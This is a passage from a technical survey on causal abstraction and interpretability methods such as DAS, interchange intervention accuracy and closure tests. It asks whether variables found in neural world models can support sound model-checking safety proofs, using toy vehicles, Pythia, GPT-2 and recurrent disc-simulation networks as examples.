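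The network for "p and q" from the previous section illustrates the proof. It outputs true if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is greater than 0, and it failed three of the 16 interchanges on V₁, the variable that copies p. Real inputs produce only four activation vectors. We can number these 1 for (true, true), 2 for (true, false), 3 for (false, true) and 4 for (false, false), and choose an alignment map that sends vector k to the pair (k, k). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so we can look up V₁, or any other variable, from the first coordinate alone.

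With input 3 as the base and input 2 as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (2, 3). No input produces this pair, so we are still free to choose which activations it stands for. The high-level model outputs true, since p is true in the source and q is true in the base. So we let (2, 3) stand for n₁ = 0.6 and n₂ = 0.6, and the network computes 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and outputs true. We do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, choosing a different unused activation vector each time. All 16 interchanges now succeed without any change to the network's weights.

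We could have done the same for a very different algorithm. Suppose the high-level model first computes whether p and q differ and then outputs true if p is true and they don't differ. Its outputs are the same as those of "p and q", so to score 100% again we only have to assign some of the mixed pairs to different activations. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough unused activation vectors, because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many inputs.

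In this construction, the map identifies the base and source inputs, computes the algorithm's answer itself, and selects activations that make the network produce that answer. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but allowing every map finds every variable in every network, and there is no principled way to set a limit in between.

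### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might not find it, and a map that memorises its training examples might fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps and scored them on held-out examples.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest language models learn the task, but models of every size reached an IIA of 100% with randomly initialised weights. Small networks with random weights also reached an IIA of over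 80% on a task from the original DAS experiments, comparing two pairs of objects.

The map needed for a high score became simpler during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every point, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training makes the variable accessible to a simple map. Sutter and colleagues find this interpretation intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

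With flexible maps, the scores also no longer showed where a variable is stored. In the pair-comparison network, the linear map's score fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the two equalities were no longer easy to extract there. With the non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers.

However, even the non-linear map stayed near 50% on new examples when the algorithm's only variable was the identity of the first object. Its accuracy on the training set was over 99% with 1,000 training examples, but no more than 55% with 1.28 million. A perfect map should exist here too, but it is probably too complicated for the invertible network to represent.

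### Fresh inputs and known answers

The untrained language models passed a test on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the non-linear map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map scored reasonably high. Held-out examples are therefore a weak check if they closely resemble the training examples. A better test changes something that the proposed variable should not depend on.

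Another check is to score a high-level model known to be wrong. Lu and colleagues did this for binary increment, with numbers that are hard to explain. Sutter and colleagues ran a cleaner version by first training a network to use a particular algorithm. The task was to compute

(a and b) or (b and c)

where a, b and c each record whether two vectors match. The same answer comes from b and (a or c), which has different intermediate variables. They trained one network to hold "a and b" and "b and c" in its second layer. In that layer, a linear map scored about 100% for the algorithm the network had learned and about 75% for the other. For a second network trained on the other algorithm, the linear scores were again about 100% for the right algorithm and about 65% for the wrong one. With the non-linear map, the right and wrong algorithms scored almost the same.

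These experiments are the best argument for restricting the map, because the right answer was known in advance. They also show why a score needs a comparison: a wrong algorithm reached an IIA of 75%, which could be mistaken for partial success.

The restriction to linear maps may be reasonable for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. But it also cited small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, with non-linear representations. If a world model has a recurrent part, a search limited to rotations might therefore miss the variables needed to verify it.

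### Linear maps can mislead too

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example of a linear network with three neurons. The network receives a number x, sets h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is x. Only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ does not affect the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were not always 0.

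Now we swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. With x = 3 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if we had replaced the stored number, but h₃ still holds 3. The swap changes the output because h₁ differs between the inputs and h₂ affects the output, although the network itself never connects h₁ to h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find a direction in a feed-forward block that earlier researchers had judged unimportant for the task. Swapping along this direction cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 47% on average, although swapping the block's entire activation vector didn't cut it at all. They then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. This should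 have made little difference if the direction was genuine, but the effect fell to 13.5%. In the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, a direction found by DAS kept most of its effect under the same check.

The direction in the feed-forward block reversed the model's answer in only 4% of cases, so it would not have passed an IIA test. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues questioned whether such directions are illusions. They argued that a genuine representation may partly lie in directions that later layers ignore, and that the swaps still predict and control the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that, in the three-neuron example, rotating the coordinates gives the "illusory" direction the role of the genuine one.

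In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) present a case that is harder to defend, where one direction separates inputs by some property and another steers an unrelated output. If the inputs form tight enough clusters that are far enough apart, an invertible linear map can join the two directions, so that the property appears to control the output. They call this a parasite feature and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

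To demonstrate this, they made up a grammar rule in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent language model follows this rule. But swapping the subject's gender, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates, strongly shifted a Pythia model between singular and plural verbs. A rotation alone had a weaker but nontrivial effect.

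Sutter, Yao and colleagues then applied the same kind of map to the carry in two-digit addition, for which Mueller and colleagues had found no convincing variable in Llama-3.1 8B. This time the swaps worked, but deleting the two directions barely changed the model's accuracy. It got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before and about 99.1% after deleting two random directions. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was also perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by ten. For a genuine rule, that a singular subject takes a singular verb, the two corresponding directions could be aligned. The deletion test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, but together with the geometry it makes a strong case that the model doesn't use this variable to add, despite the high score.

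### Several high-level models can fit one network

Even without a flexible map or a misleading direction, the variables may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits. They tried two algorithms for XOR and every way of assigning each algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. Both algorithms had assignments with an IIA of 100%, 159 in total.

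The median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. Nobody can enumerate the assignments in a large network, so it is unclear how far these results apply to one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions does not always settle where each variable is represented.

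Méloux and colleagues say the two algorithms are a problem for anyone who wants to know how the network really computes XOR, because they are rival explanations. Either algorithm is enough for predicting or controlling the network. They compare the algorithms to two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

### A model checker can use any sound abstraction

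Verification is on the practical side of this divide. The soundness proof for existential abstraction works with any state map τ, so a checker doesn't need the network's true variables, or a unique set of them. It can even use a variable that the system never computes. For the toy vehicle, with distance d and speed s, define

m = d − s(s − 1)/2

The subtracted term is the distance the vehicle needs to brake to a stop, which is 1 unit from a speed of 2 and 3 units from a speed of 3. So m is the distance that would be left after braking. We use just two cells, one for m > 0 and one for m ≤ 0.

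- In every initial state, d is at least 4 and s is at most 2, so m is at least 3.
- Braking leaves m unchanged, because each unit of distance the vehicle covers is one unit less that it still needs.
- Coasting happens only when d is at least 4. Afterwards d is at least 2, so m is at least 1.

There is therefore no edge from m > 0 to m ≤ 0. A collision means d = 0, which makes m zero or negative, so the vehicle can never collide. This proof was not possible with the cells Far, Near and Hit. If the speed limit rises to 3, the edge appears, as it should, because coasting from d = 4 at a speed of 3 takes m from 1 to −2. We would not have found m through an interchange test, because the vehicle's rules use only d and s.

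Not every map that gives the right cells is useful, though. Let c be 1 if the vehicle will ever collide and 0 if it won't. By definition, no step leads from c = 0 to c = 1, so c also gives a perfect two-cell abstraction. But to find c for a state, we must first solve the safety problem. For the vehicle's 30 states, c = 0 exactly when m > 0, but m is more useful because it has a short formula, which let us reason about all the states at once.

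The map in the 2025 theorem has the same defect as c. It assigns values by identifying the input and running the algorithm on it, so proving something about a cell requires first proving it about the map. With DAS and thresholds, a few inequalities describe a cell completely. An invertible neural network is between the two, because it gives a formula but requires the verifier to analyse two networks instead of one.

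If the verifier uses a parasite feature to define the cells but checks every omitted edge against the world model F itself, the proof remains sound. The cells will probably match F's behavior poorly, so there will be many edges and many false alarms, and the search for variables will have been wasted. The proof can become unsound if the verifier instead copies the transitions from the high-level algorithm because its IIA was high, since any error in the algorithm then becomes a missing edge.

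### A wrong cause that passes the test

Such an error can remain even when agreement is perfect and the map is as simple as possible. Suppose a network receives readings from two speed sensors, X₁ and X₂, each either 0 (slow) or 1 (fast). It copies X₁ to an intermediate neuron X₃, copies X₃ to its output, and ignores X₂. The two sensors always match in the recorded data, so the only recorded inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

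The high-level model is a chain that copies Y₁ to Y₂ and Y₂ to the output. The state map reads Y₁ from X₂, the sensor that the network ignores, and Y₂ from X₃. The two models agree on both inputs, and they also agree when we intervene on the intermediate variable. For example, if we set X₃ to 1 on the input (0, 0), the network outputs 1, and so does the high-level model when we set Y₂ to 1. The abstraction is perfect by this test, but it has the wrong sensor as the cause. If the sensors ever disagree because the input is (1, 0), the high-level model predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

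Limiting the map to rotations, or even to single neurons, wouldn't help, because this map already reads only single neurons. Overwriting X₂ alone would reveal the mistake, since the output wouldn't change. But this intervention creates a combination of readings that never occurs in the data, and a test that intervenes only on intermediate variables doesn't include it.

Arguably, the abstraction is correct for the inputs it was meant to cover and only needs to state the condition X₁ = X₂. That may be enough for explaining typical behaviour, but a safety proof must also show that the condition holds in every reachable hidden state. If F always keeps the two copies equal, the verifier can use either one, regardless of which is the cause. But the high-level model may lack a transition that the network can make if F can make the copies differ.

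## Do the variables found in world models form a state that can be stepped forward?

Most interchange tests follow a single pass through a network's layers, as when Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a feed-forward network. A model checker applies the transition rule repeatedly, so it needs variables whose current values, together with the action, determine their next values. Variables can pass every interchange test without having this property, called closure.

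### A variable that can be set but not stepped

Suppose the toy vehicle's hidden state holds the distance d and the speed s, and a warning light comes on when d is 3 or less. Let "zone" be a variable with values Far, Near and Hit. If we copy d from a source run into another run, the light is always on if the source run was in Near or Hit, and off otherwise. Zone therefore has an IIA of 100%. But the current zone doesn't determine the next one, because two vehicles in Far at the same speed can end up in different zones.

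We can expose this by reversing the swap, keeping the variable and replacing everything else. For example, a vehicle with distance d = 4 and speed s = 1 moves to the Near zone in the next step. If we keep its distance but replace its speed with 0 from another run, it stays at distance 4, so its next zone is Far.

The same test works for a variable that DAS located in a subspace. Exchanging base and source in the DAS formula gives a hybrid with the base's coordinates inside the subspace and the source's everywhere else. If the state map τ depends only on the subspace, the hybrid lies in the same cell as the base. Closure then requires both to reach the same cell after the same action. A single failure disproves closure, although the hybrid may be a state that the world model never reaches. Success on a sample of pairs doesn't prove closure.

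A safety proof can work without full closure, and a variable that is not closed can become closed when it is made coarser. The stopping margin from the previous section, m = d − s(s − 1)/2, is the distance that would be left after braking. Coasting reduces m by s, so the exact value of m is not closed. The states (5, 0) and (5, 1) both have m = 5, but one step later m is 5 for the first vehicle and 4 for the second. The sign of m is closed for speeds up to 2, because a positive margin stays positive and a margin of zero or less never becomes positive.

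We can use this sign to split Near in two:

| Cell | Cells it can reach in one step |
|---|---|
| Far | Far; Near with m > 0 |
| Near with m > 0 | Near with m > 0 |
| Near with m ≤ 0 | Hit |
| Hit | Hit |

Braking leaves m unchanged, so "Near with m > 0" leads only to itself, and no path from Far reaches Hit. Far is still not closed, but the proof still holds because both cells it leads to are safe. The proof needs only what verification researchers call an inductive invariant, a set of cells that contains every initial state, contains no bad state, and has no step leading out of it.

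### Swaps at single time steps

The definition of causal abstraction extends to networks that run in a loop. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that one can "unravel" such a system through time, which removes the loop by giving every step its own copy of the variables. The variables are closed if one state map and one high-level rule fit every pair of neighbouring steps, for every hidden state.

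The closest work to DAS over time uses counting tasks. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to read 1 to 20 symbols followed by a trigger, then output the same number of symbols and an end marker. Their candidate program has two variables, Count and Phase. Count goes up by 1 for each symbol before the trigger and down by 1 for each output symbol, and Phase records whether the trigger has appeared. The next values of both variables depend only on their current values and the incoming symbol, so the high-level state is closed.

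Grant and colleagues used DAS to look for the variables Count and Phase in the hidden states of two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. Swapping in a different count changes when the network should stop, possibly many symbols later, so the network has to carry the new value forward by itself. Some of the networks kept such a count, though its values lie along a continuum instead of being sharply separate. The match between network and program ranged from very high to complete failure, depending on the architecture, the network's size and details of the task.

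Shallow transformers recomputed the count from all the earlier symbols at every step instead of keeping a running total. A model checker for a world model that worked this way would have to treat the whole window of past inputs as the state.

Good behaviour after a swap shows that the network usually replies correctly from the altered state. It doesn't establish closure, which requires every hidden state with the same Count and Phase to lead to the same next values of both. A counting task also has no environment to predict. A short search found no study that locates variables in a world model with DAS and then tests whether they are closed over time. *RolloutFaith* (2026), which audits persistent interventions in a visual world model, may come closer to doing this.

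*Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026) tested closure for another low-dimensional state. It compared a recurrent model's full hidden state with two coordinates and a quadratic update rule. The two coordinates captured one-step closure and the coarse pattern of transitions, but the rest of the hidden state held further information about the task and slow drift. A state that predicts the next step well may therefore omit information that matters later.

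### A four-dimensional patch that redirects a rollout

Two papers from Fudan University follow an intervention through many steps of a world model. Their environment is deterministic, with two discs that move around a square arena and bounce off the walls and each other. The position and velocity of each disc, eight numbers in total, describe the environment's state completely. The world model is a recurrent network with a hidden state of 192 numbers.

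Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, asked whether one small edit to the hidden state could make the network continue as if a disc had a different velocity. They trained the network on ordinary runs and on copies in which they had changed one velocity component partway through. They then constructed the edit, or patch, as follows:

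1. Run the network twice on the same history, but change one velocity component in the observation at step 7 of the second run. Subtract the first hidden state from the second. Repeat this for 1,024 cases.
2. Find the r directions that account for most of the squared length of these differences. Call the matrix of these directions Uᵣ.
3. Fit a linear formula that takes the eight physical numbers and the desired velocity change, and gives the r distances to move along these directions. Call this list of distances c.
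4. In a new run, replace the hidden state h with h + Uᵣc, once, and let the network continue for 12 steps without any further observations.

Before testing, they fixed the values of r to try (1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32) and the criteria for success. A value passed if the patched rollouts met the criteria in at least two of three trained networks. To count, a network had to succeed separately on runs in which the discs did not collide and on runs in which they would have touched and the edit changed their paths substantially. Patches with one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that passed, though three was not on the list.

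Liu and Chen then froze the procedure, including r and the criteria, and trained three new networks from different random starting weights. Each network got its own directions and formula. The table gives the share of test runs that met all the criteria.

| New network | Runs without a collision | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1%, too low to pass | 97.3% |

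Two of the three networks passed both parts, enough to satisfy the replication rule. Random patches of the same size failed in all three networks. The directions and formula fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again in two of the three networks.

The patch also worked for changes to both velocity components of one disc, although Liu and Chen had fitted its directions and formula only to single changes. In 101 new test runs per network, the median success rate over three networks was 90%, compared with 97% when the network received the edited observation directly. For networks also trained on double changes, these rates were 98% and 99%.

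When two changes were made together, their effect on the hidden state was only roughly the sum of their separate effects, so addition is at best a partial explanation of why double changes work. On a scale where 0 means an exact sum, the mismatch was 0.86 for networks trained without any edited runs, 0.62 for those trained on single changes, and 0.50 for those trained on double changes too.

Liu and Chen tested edits to position by moving one disc 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units along one axis and fitting a patch in the same way. The patched rollouts met the basic accuracy criteria in all three networks, but so did rollouts with a random patch or no patch, apparently because the shifts were too small for those criteria to detect. The check with a patch for the wrong disc failed in every network. The test therefore couldn't show that the patch controls position information, though the networks may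 still contain it.

### Why four directions are not a four-number state

The patch needs four directions, and the arena has four velocity components. Liu and Chen explicitly reject the reading that each direction stores one component and that the four together form a high-level state. They do not assign a physical meaning to any of the directions, and they describe the patch as a compact way to intervene on the network's dynamics.

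Even if the directions stored the velocities perfectly, four velocities couldn't form a closed state. Whether a disc's velocity changes in the next step depends on whether it hits something, which depends on the positions. Consistent with this, the formula for making the patch needs all eight physical numbers.

The network's own dynamics give more direct evidence. Liu and Chen fitted a linear approximation to a single step and used it to measure the effect of a movement along the four directions. Between 1.6% and 2.8% of the effect stayed within those directions, and the rest passed to the other dimensions of the hidden state.

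Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed the patch to see where it went. Let δₖ be the difference between the patched and unpatched hidden states after k steps. For a small difference, calculus gives

δₖ₊₁ ≈ Jₖδₖ

Here Jₖ is the Jacobian, a 192 × 192 matrix that describes how a small change to the hidden state at step k changes the hidden state at step k + 1. The same matrices carry the original four directions U forward:

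Uₖ = Jₖ₋₁ … J₁J₀U

The columns of Uₖ span a subspace we can call the transported plane, although it is usually four-dimensional. Each Jacobian depends on the current hidden state, so every run has its own transported planes. Chen and Liu measured how much of the squared length of δₖ lay in the original plane and how much lay in the transported one. The ranges cover the medians for three networks.

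| Share of the squared length | After 1 step | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the original plane | 0.8% to 13.7% | 1.4% to 10.6% |
| In the transported plane | 86.9% to 97.4% | 87.8% to 98.3% |

For comparison, a random vector in 192 dimensions has on average 4/192, or about 2%, of its squared length in any given four-dimensional plane. After one step, most of the correction lay outside the original plane, and in some networks the part still inside it was no larger than expected by chance.

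These figures come from the same 1,024 cases used to fit the patch. Chen and Liu therefore repeated the measurement on separate cases in nine networks, after excluding a tenth network that had failed a check of its ordinary predictions. The median share in the transported plane was between 90.7% and 98.7%.

They also tested whether the transported correction still improved the network's performance. At steps 1 to 10, they took the unpatched hidden state, added the correction predicted by the Jacobians, and ran the network from there. On a scale where 0 is the unpatched run and 1 is the improvement from the original patch, the median scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.03. In seven of the nine networks, the correction also passed a stricter test that required it to beat several controls.

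An LSTM with about the same number of parameters gave similar results. Its hidden state had 384 numbers, its patch needed six directions, and the transported space held 93.6% to 99.7% of the correction. This patch had an advantage because the experimenters computed it from the hidden state that the LSTM produced after seeing the edited observation.

The high shares are not very surprising, because in any smooth network the Jacobians carry a small enough change forward almost exactly, whatever its original direction. A transported plane would therefore capture the change even if the network had no compact state. The experiments show that the approximation remains useful for patches large enough to redirect the discs, but they don't show that four coordinates summarise the network's memory.

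Chen and Liu also used a linear approximation at the unpatched hidden state to predict how the full patch would change the next eight steps of output. The median error was between 19% and 116% of the size of the actual change. The patch altered which directions in the hidden state had the most influence on the future. These directions moved toward those of a network that had itself observed the new velocity, though only very slightly in one of the three networks. A verifier therefore can't rely on a linear approximation made at one hidden state to cover a whole cell of them.

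### What a moving plane means for a fixed state map

A model checker uses the same state map τ at every step. Suppose τ uses only the four original directions and divides the space they span into cells. Immediately after the patch, the patched and unpatched hidden states may lie in different cells. One step later, most of the difference has moved to directions that τ doesn't use, so the two states may fall into the same cell but still evolve differently. If they later enter different cells, τ can't be closed.

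Using the transported planes instead would not solve the problem. We need the Jacobians to find them, and we need the full hidden state at every step to compute the Jacobians. This would prevent the high-level model from running on its own, which is what we built it to do.

However, a moving plane does not rule out a fixed, non-linear state map. For example, a hidden state could have two numbers, x and y, with every step turning the point (x, y) by 90 degrees around the origin. The point's distance from the origin, a non-linear function of x and y, could represent a disc's speed. A patch that raises the speed from 3 to 4 then moves the point from (3, 0) to (4, 0). After one step, the unpatched point is at (0, 3) and the patched one is at (0, 4). The difference between them was entirely along x and is now entirely along y, the transported direction.

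A state map that reads x would fail here, because both points now have x = 0. But the map

τ(x, y) = √(x² + y²)

gives 3 for the unpatched run and 4 for the patched run at every step. It is fixed, simple and perfectly closed. The direction in which it is most sensitive changes as the point moves around the circle, and an experiment that followed only small patches would see a moving line.

The Fudan network's decoder is a natural candidate for such a map. It is a fixed non-linear function that turns the 192 hidden numbers into the eight physical ones at every step. In the simulator, those eight numbers are closed. One could test whether the decoder's output is also closed in the network by finding pairs of hidden states that decode to the same eight numbers, stepping both forward, and comparing the results. Chen and Liu write that their experiments neither establish nor rule out a closed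 reduced state, and that researchers have to test closure directly.

Their setting was also unusually favourable for finding one. The network received slightly noisy positions and velocities as numbers, whereas a world model that learns from video has to infer velocities. All the actions were zero, but a checker has to consider every permitted action.

### Positions without velocities

Studies of world models trained on images have mostly asked whether the activations contain familiar quantities and whether changing those quantities has an effect. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS is a transformer that turns each frame into 16 tokens, and DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion, which gradually removes noise.

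Linear probes on both models explained at least 95% of the variance in the ball's position in Pong. In Breakout, the best probes on IRIS explained 85% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position but only 58% in its vertical position. They recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels.

Zhang then shifted the activations in one layer of IRIS along the directions found by the probes. The size of the shift had a correlation of 0.97 with the size of the change in the predicted next token. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because a larger shift along almost any direction would tend to change the prediction more. Zhang did not compare the probe directions with random ones, check whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place, or run the model for further steps.

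Closure would fail even if these interventions had worked perfectly. The probes covered positions and scores but not velocities, and positions alone don't determine the next positions, as the pole-balancing task CartPole showed.

Velocity can be harder to isolate than position. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied two families of video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, using videos of a single moving ball. Speed could be read from the earliest layers. The direction of motion became readable only about a third of the way through the layers, and it was spread over many dimensions.

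To count these dimensions, Joseph and colleagues trained a linear probe, removed the direction it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes performed no better than chance, which took about 40 to 50 rounds. They then tried to change the ball's direction of motion by editing the activations. An edit along one probe's direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees, but a coordinated edit along all of them reduced it to less than half a degree.

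A search for a single direction, such as the one that worked for binary addition, would therefore miss this variable. But the high-level model could still represent all 50 dimensions with one variable. The world models arrange directions of motion in a ring, so a checker could divide the ring into eight sectors and give the variable eight values. The many dimensions make it harder to describe which activations belong to each sector, and so harder to prove where every one of them goes next.

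Joseph and colleagues worked with frozen encoders and judged their edits by decoding the direction of motion from the edited activations. They did not have a model predict later frames from those activations. They also found that the activations used to judge whether a video is physically possible had almost nothing in common with those that encode direction of motion. They take this as evidence against a compact set of physical variables that the models reuse for every task. If that is right, a state map built for one safety property may not help with another.

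When the present values of a set of variables aren't enough to predict the next ones, one can add past values. *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) does this for complex robots. It predicts a small set of task-specific quantities from a window of recent steps, because their present values don't reveal everything about the motors, contacts and terrain. For a model checker, the state is then the whole window. With ten cells, a window of four steps has up to 10⁴ combinations, not counting actions.

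### Training a world model to have a consistent state

One can train a smaller world model from the start to have a state that evolves consistently, instead of searching a finished network for closed variables. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) does this with an encoder that turns three successive frames into 32 numbers and a second network that predicts how fast those numbers change. The main version has 263,000 parameters, while the DreamerV3 model used for comparison has 17 million.

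The training condition resembles closure. If E is the encoder, xₜ the recent observations at time t, and F the learned step, then for every number of steps j

E(xₜ₊ⱼ) = Fʲ(E(xₜ))

where Fʲ means applying F j times with the recorded actions. In other words, encoding now and stepping the model forward must give the same result as waiting and encoding then. The environment takes the place of the large network, and the encoder takes the place of τ.

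Earlier methods often trained only on the next step. Schmidt and colleagues trained on up to 40 steps and made the network predict a rate of change, so F adds a small correction to the current state. They cite *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, for the finding that standard predictors fail to model velocity information.

The result was scored by latent rollout consistency, the share of the variance in the encoded future states that the model's rollouts explain. Averaged over three simulated control tasks, it was 96% to 98% after one second, compared with 37% to 51% for similar models trained on single steps. After 30 steps it was 73% to 86%, compared with 0% for the single-step models. DreamerV3 scored 52% after one second, but it had learned from different data, which may account for part of the gap.

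Good control did not require high consistency. On CartPole, DreamerV3 earned 899 of 1,000 points. The two versions of world2vec, which were not trained on rewards, earned 221 and 232 when given images. On the other two tasks, moving an arm and swinging up a pendulum, the better version of world2vec beat DreamerV3.

High consistency doesn't guarantee a useful state either. An encoder that turns every image into the same 32 numbers is perfectly consistent, and so is a state map with only one cell. Schmidt and colleagues add terms to the training objective to prevent this collapse, but the encoder can still lose some information. In one test on CartPole, a version of world2vec had a consistency of 89% after one second, while a network trained to recover the physical state from its 32 numbers explained only 39% of the variance. The model predicted its own state well even though that state left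 out much of the physical one. A checker needs variables that are closed and also separate safe states from unsafe ones.

World2vec doesn't remove the need for high-level states. Its hidden state has 32 numbers, which is smaller than DreamerV3's but still continuous. Dividing each number into just "low" and "high" already gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Schmidt and colleagues also did not intervene on these numbers to find out what each contributes.

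One variant replaces the network inside F with a sum of polynomial terms and pushes most of their coefficients towards zero. This could make the verifier's work easier, because a short polynomial is much easier to analyse over a whole cell than a neural network. On 71 chaotic systems, the variant predicted about as well as a neural network. But these systems had no actions, and the recovered equations that Schmidt and colleagues display are for one system, chosen from the ten the variant predicted best.

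### How far a world model can be reduced

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how small a closed state could be in principle, for world models used as test environments for AI agents. An agent can only choose actions and observe outcomes, so it cannot distinguish two world models that give the same outcome probabilities for every sequence of actions. A tester can therefore use whichever is more convenient.

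Rosas and colleagues consider reductions that merge states, preserve all of these probabilities, and leave a model that can still run on its own. They prove that these reductions are exactly the bisimulations, where merged states must have equal probabilities of each outcome instead of equal rewards.

Even the best bisimulation may leave more states than necessary. Suppose a world model has three states:

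- A always shows heads and stays in A.
- B always shows tails and stays in B.
- C shows heads or tails with equal probability, then moves to A after heads and to B after tails.

No two of these states behave alike, so merging identical states can't remove any of them. But the outcome probabilities from C are the average of those from A and B, so we can delete C and toss a coin to start in A or B instead.

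Some world models contain such redundancies but have no smaller equivalent with ordinary probabilities. Rosas and colleagues show that one can always remove these redundancies by allowing negative "probabilities". The resulting model still gives the correct probability for every sequence of outcomes, but its internal states are no longer states the system can be in, and one cannot simulate a path through them. Model checking depends on following such paths, so this model is a poor choice for it even though it has fewer states.

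The situation is better for predictive models, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what past actions and outcomes provide. A recurrent world model is normally predictive, because it computes its hidden state from past observations and actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that bisimulation reduces all predictive models of the same environment to the same smallest model, the ε-transducer, apart from the names of its states. Each state of the ε-transducer is a group of histories that give the same predictions for every future sequence of actions.

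So two networks with very different activations would have the same smallest closed state if both predicted the same environment perfectly. This target is more definite than the one in the interchange tests on small networks, where thousands of different alignments could score 100%. But trained networks don't predict perfectly, and two different hidden states will usually give at least slightly different predictions, so exact bisimulation would merge very few of them. Rosas and colleagues point out that merging states that are only similar distorts the predicted outcomes.

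We can get a much smaller model of the toy vehicle if the only outcome we record is whether d = 0. The vehicle's 30 combinations of distance and speed then fall into three groups: the states in which it has already collided; the single state (1, 2), from which it collides in the next step; and the 26 states from which it never collides. These groups are closed, and no smaller model gives the same record of collisions. But we have to solve the safety problem before we can sort the states into these groups, and the variable c in the previous section had the same defect.

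## How far is an average fidelity score from soundness?

Suppose an analyst has found high-level variables that do well in interchange tests and seem to be closed. The analyst would next write a transition rule for them and give it to a model checker. The checker's verdict applies to the world model F only if the rule is sound, and a high IIA doesn't show that it is.

Let Post(z, a) be the set of cells that the high-level model can enter from cell z after action a. The model is sound for F if

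τ(F(h, a)) ∈ Post(τ(h), a)

for every reachable hidden state h and every permitted action a. (As before, the cells of initial states must count as initial, and the cells of bad states as bad.) IIA, by contrast, is the share of sampled swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

| | Soundness | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| States covered | Every reachable hidden state | States that a sample of swaps produces |
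| What has to match | The next cell | The final output |
| Kind of match | The network's next cell is among those allowed | The two outputs are equal |
| Effect of one failure | The safety proof is invalid | The score falls slightly |

### A missing edge that 98% of runs never need

Suppose the toy vehicle starts 2% of its runs at a speed of 3, and the rest at a speed of 2 or less. An analyst watches some of the slower runs and proposes a high-level model with the cells Far, Near and Hit. Far has edges to itself and to Near. Near has an edge only to itself, because every braking vehicle the analyst saw stopped in time. Hit also has an edge only to itself.

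The rule "Near stays Near under braking" fits about 98% of runs. The checker finds no path from Far to Hit and reports that no collision is possible. But every run at speed 3 ends in a collision, because the vehicle starts to brake too late. The checker searches the model correctly, but the model lacks the edge from Near to Hit.

Counting steps instead of runs makes the score look even better. A colliding run breaks the rule only once, in the step from Near to Hit. If every run lasts 20 steps and 2% of runs collide, the model allows 99.9% of all steps. Existential abstraction would require the edge from Near to Hit even if only one run in a million started at speed 3, because F could still take that step.

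The failures in this example all have the same cause, which the average conceals. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found a similar pattern in a real network. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute

(o₁ and o₂) or o₃

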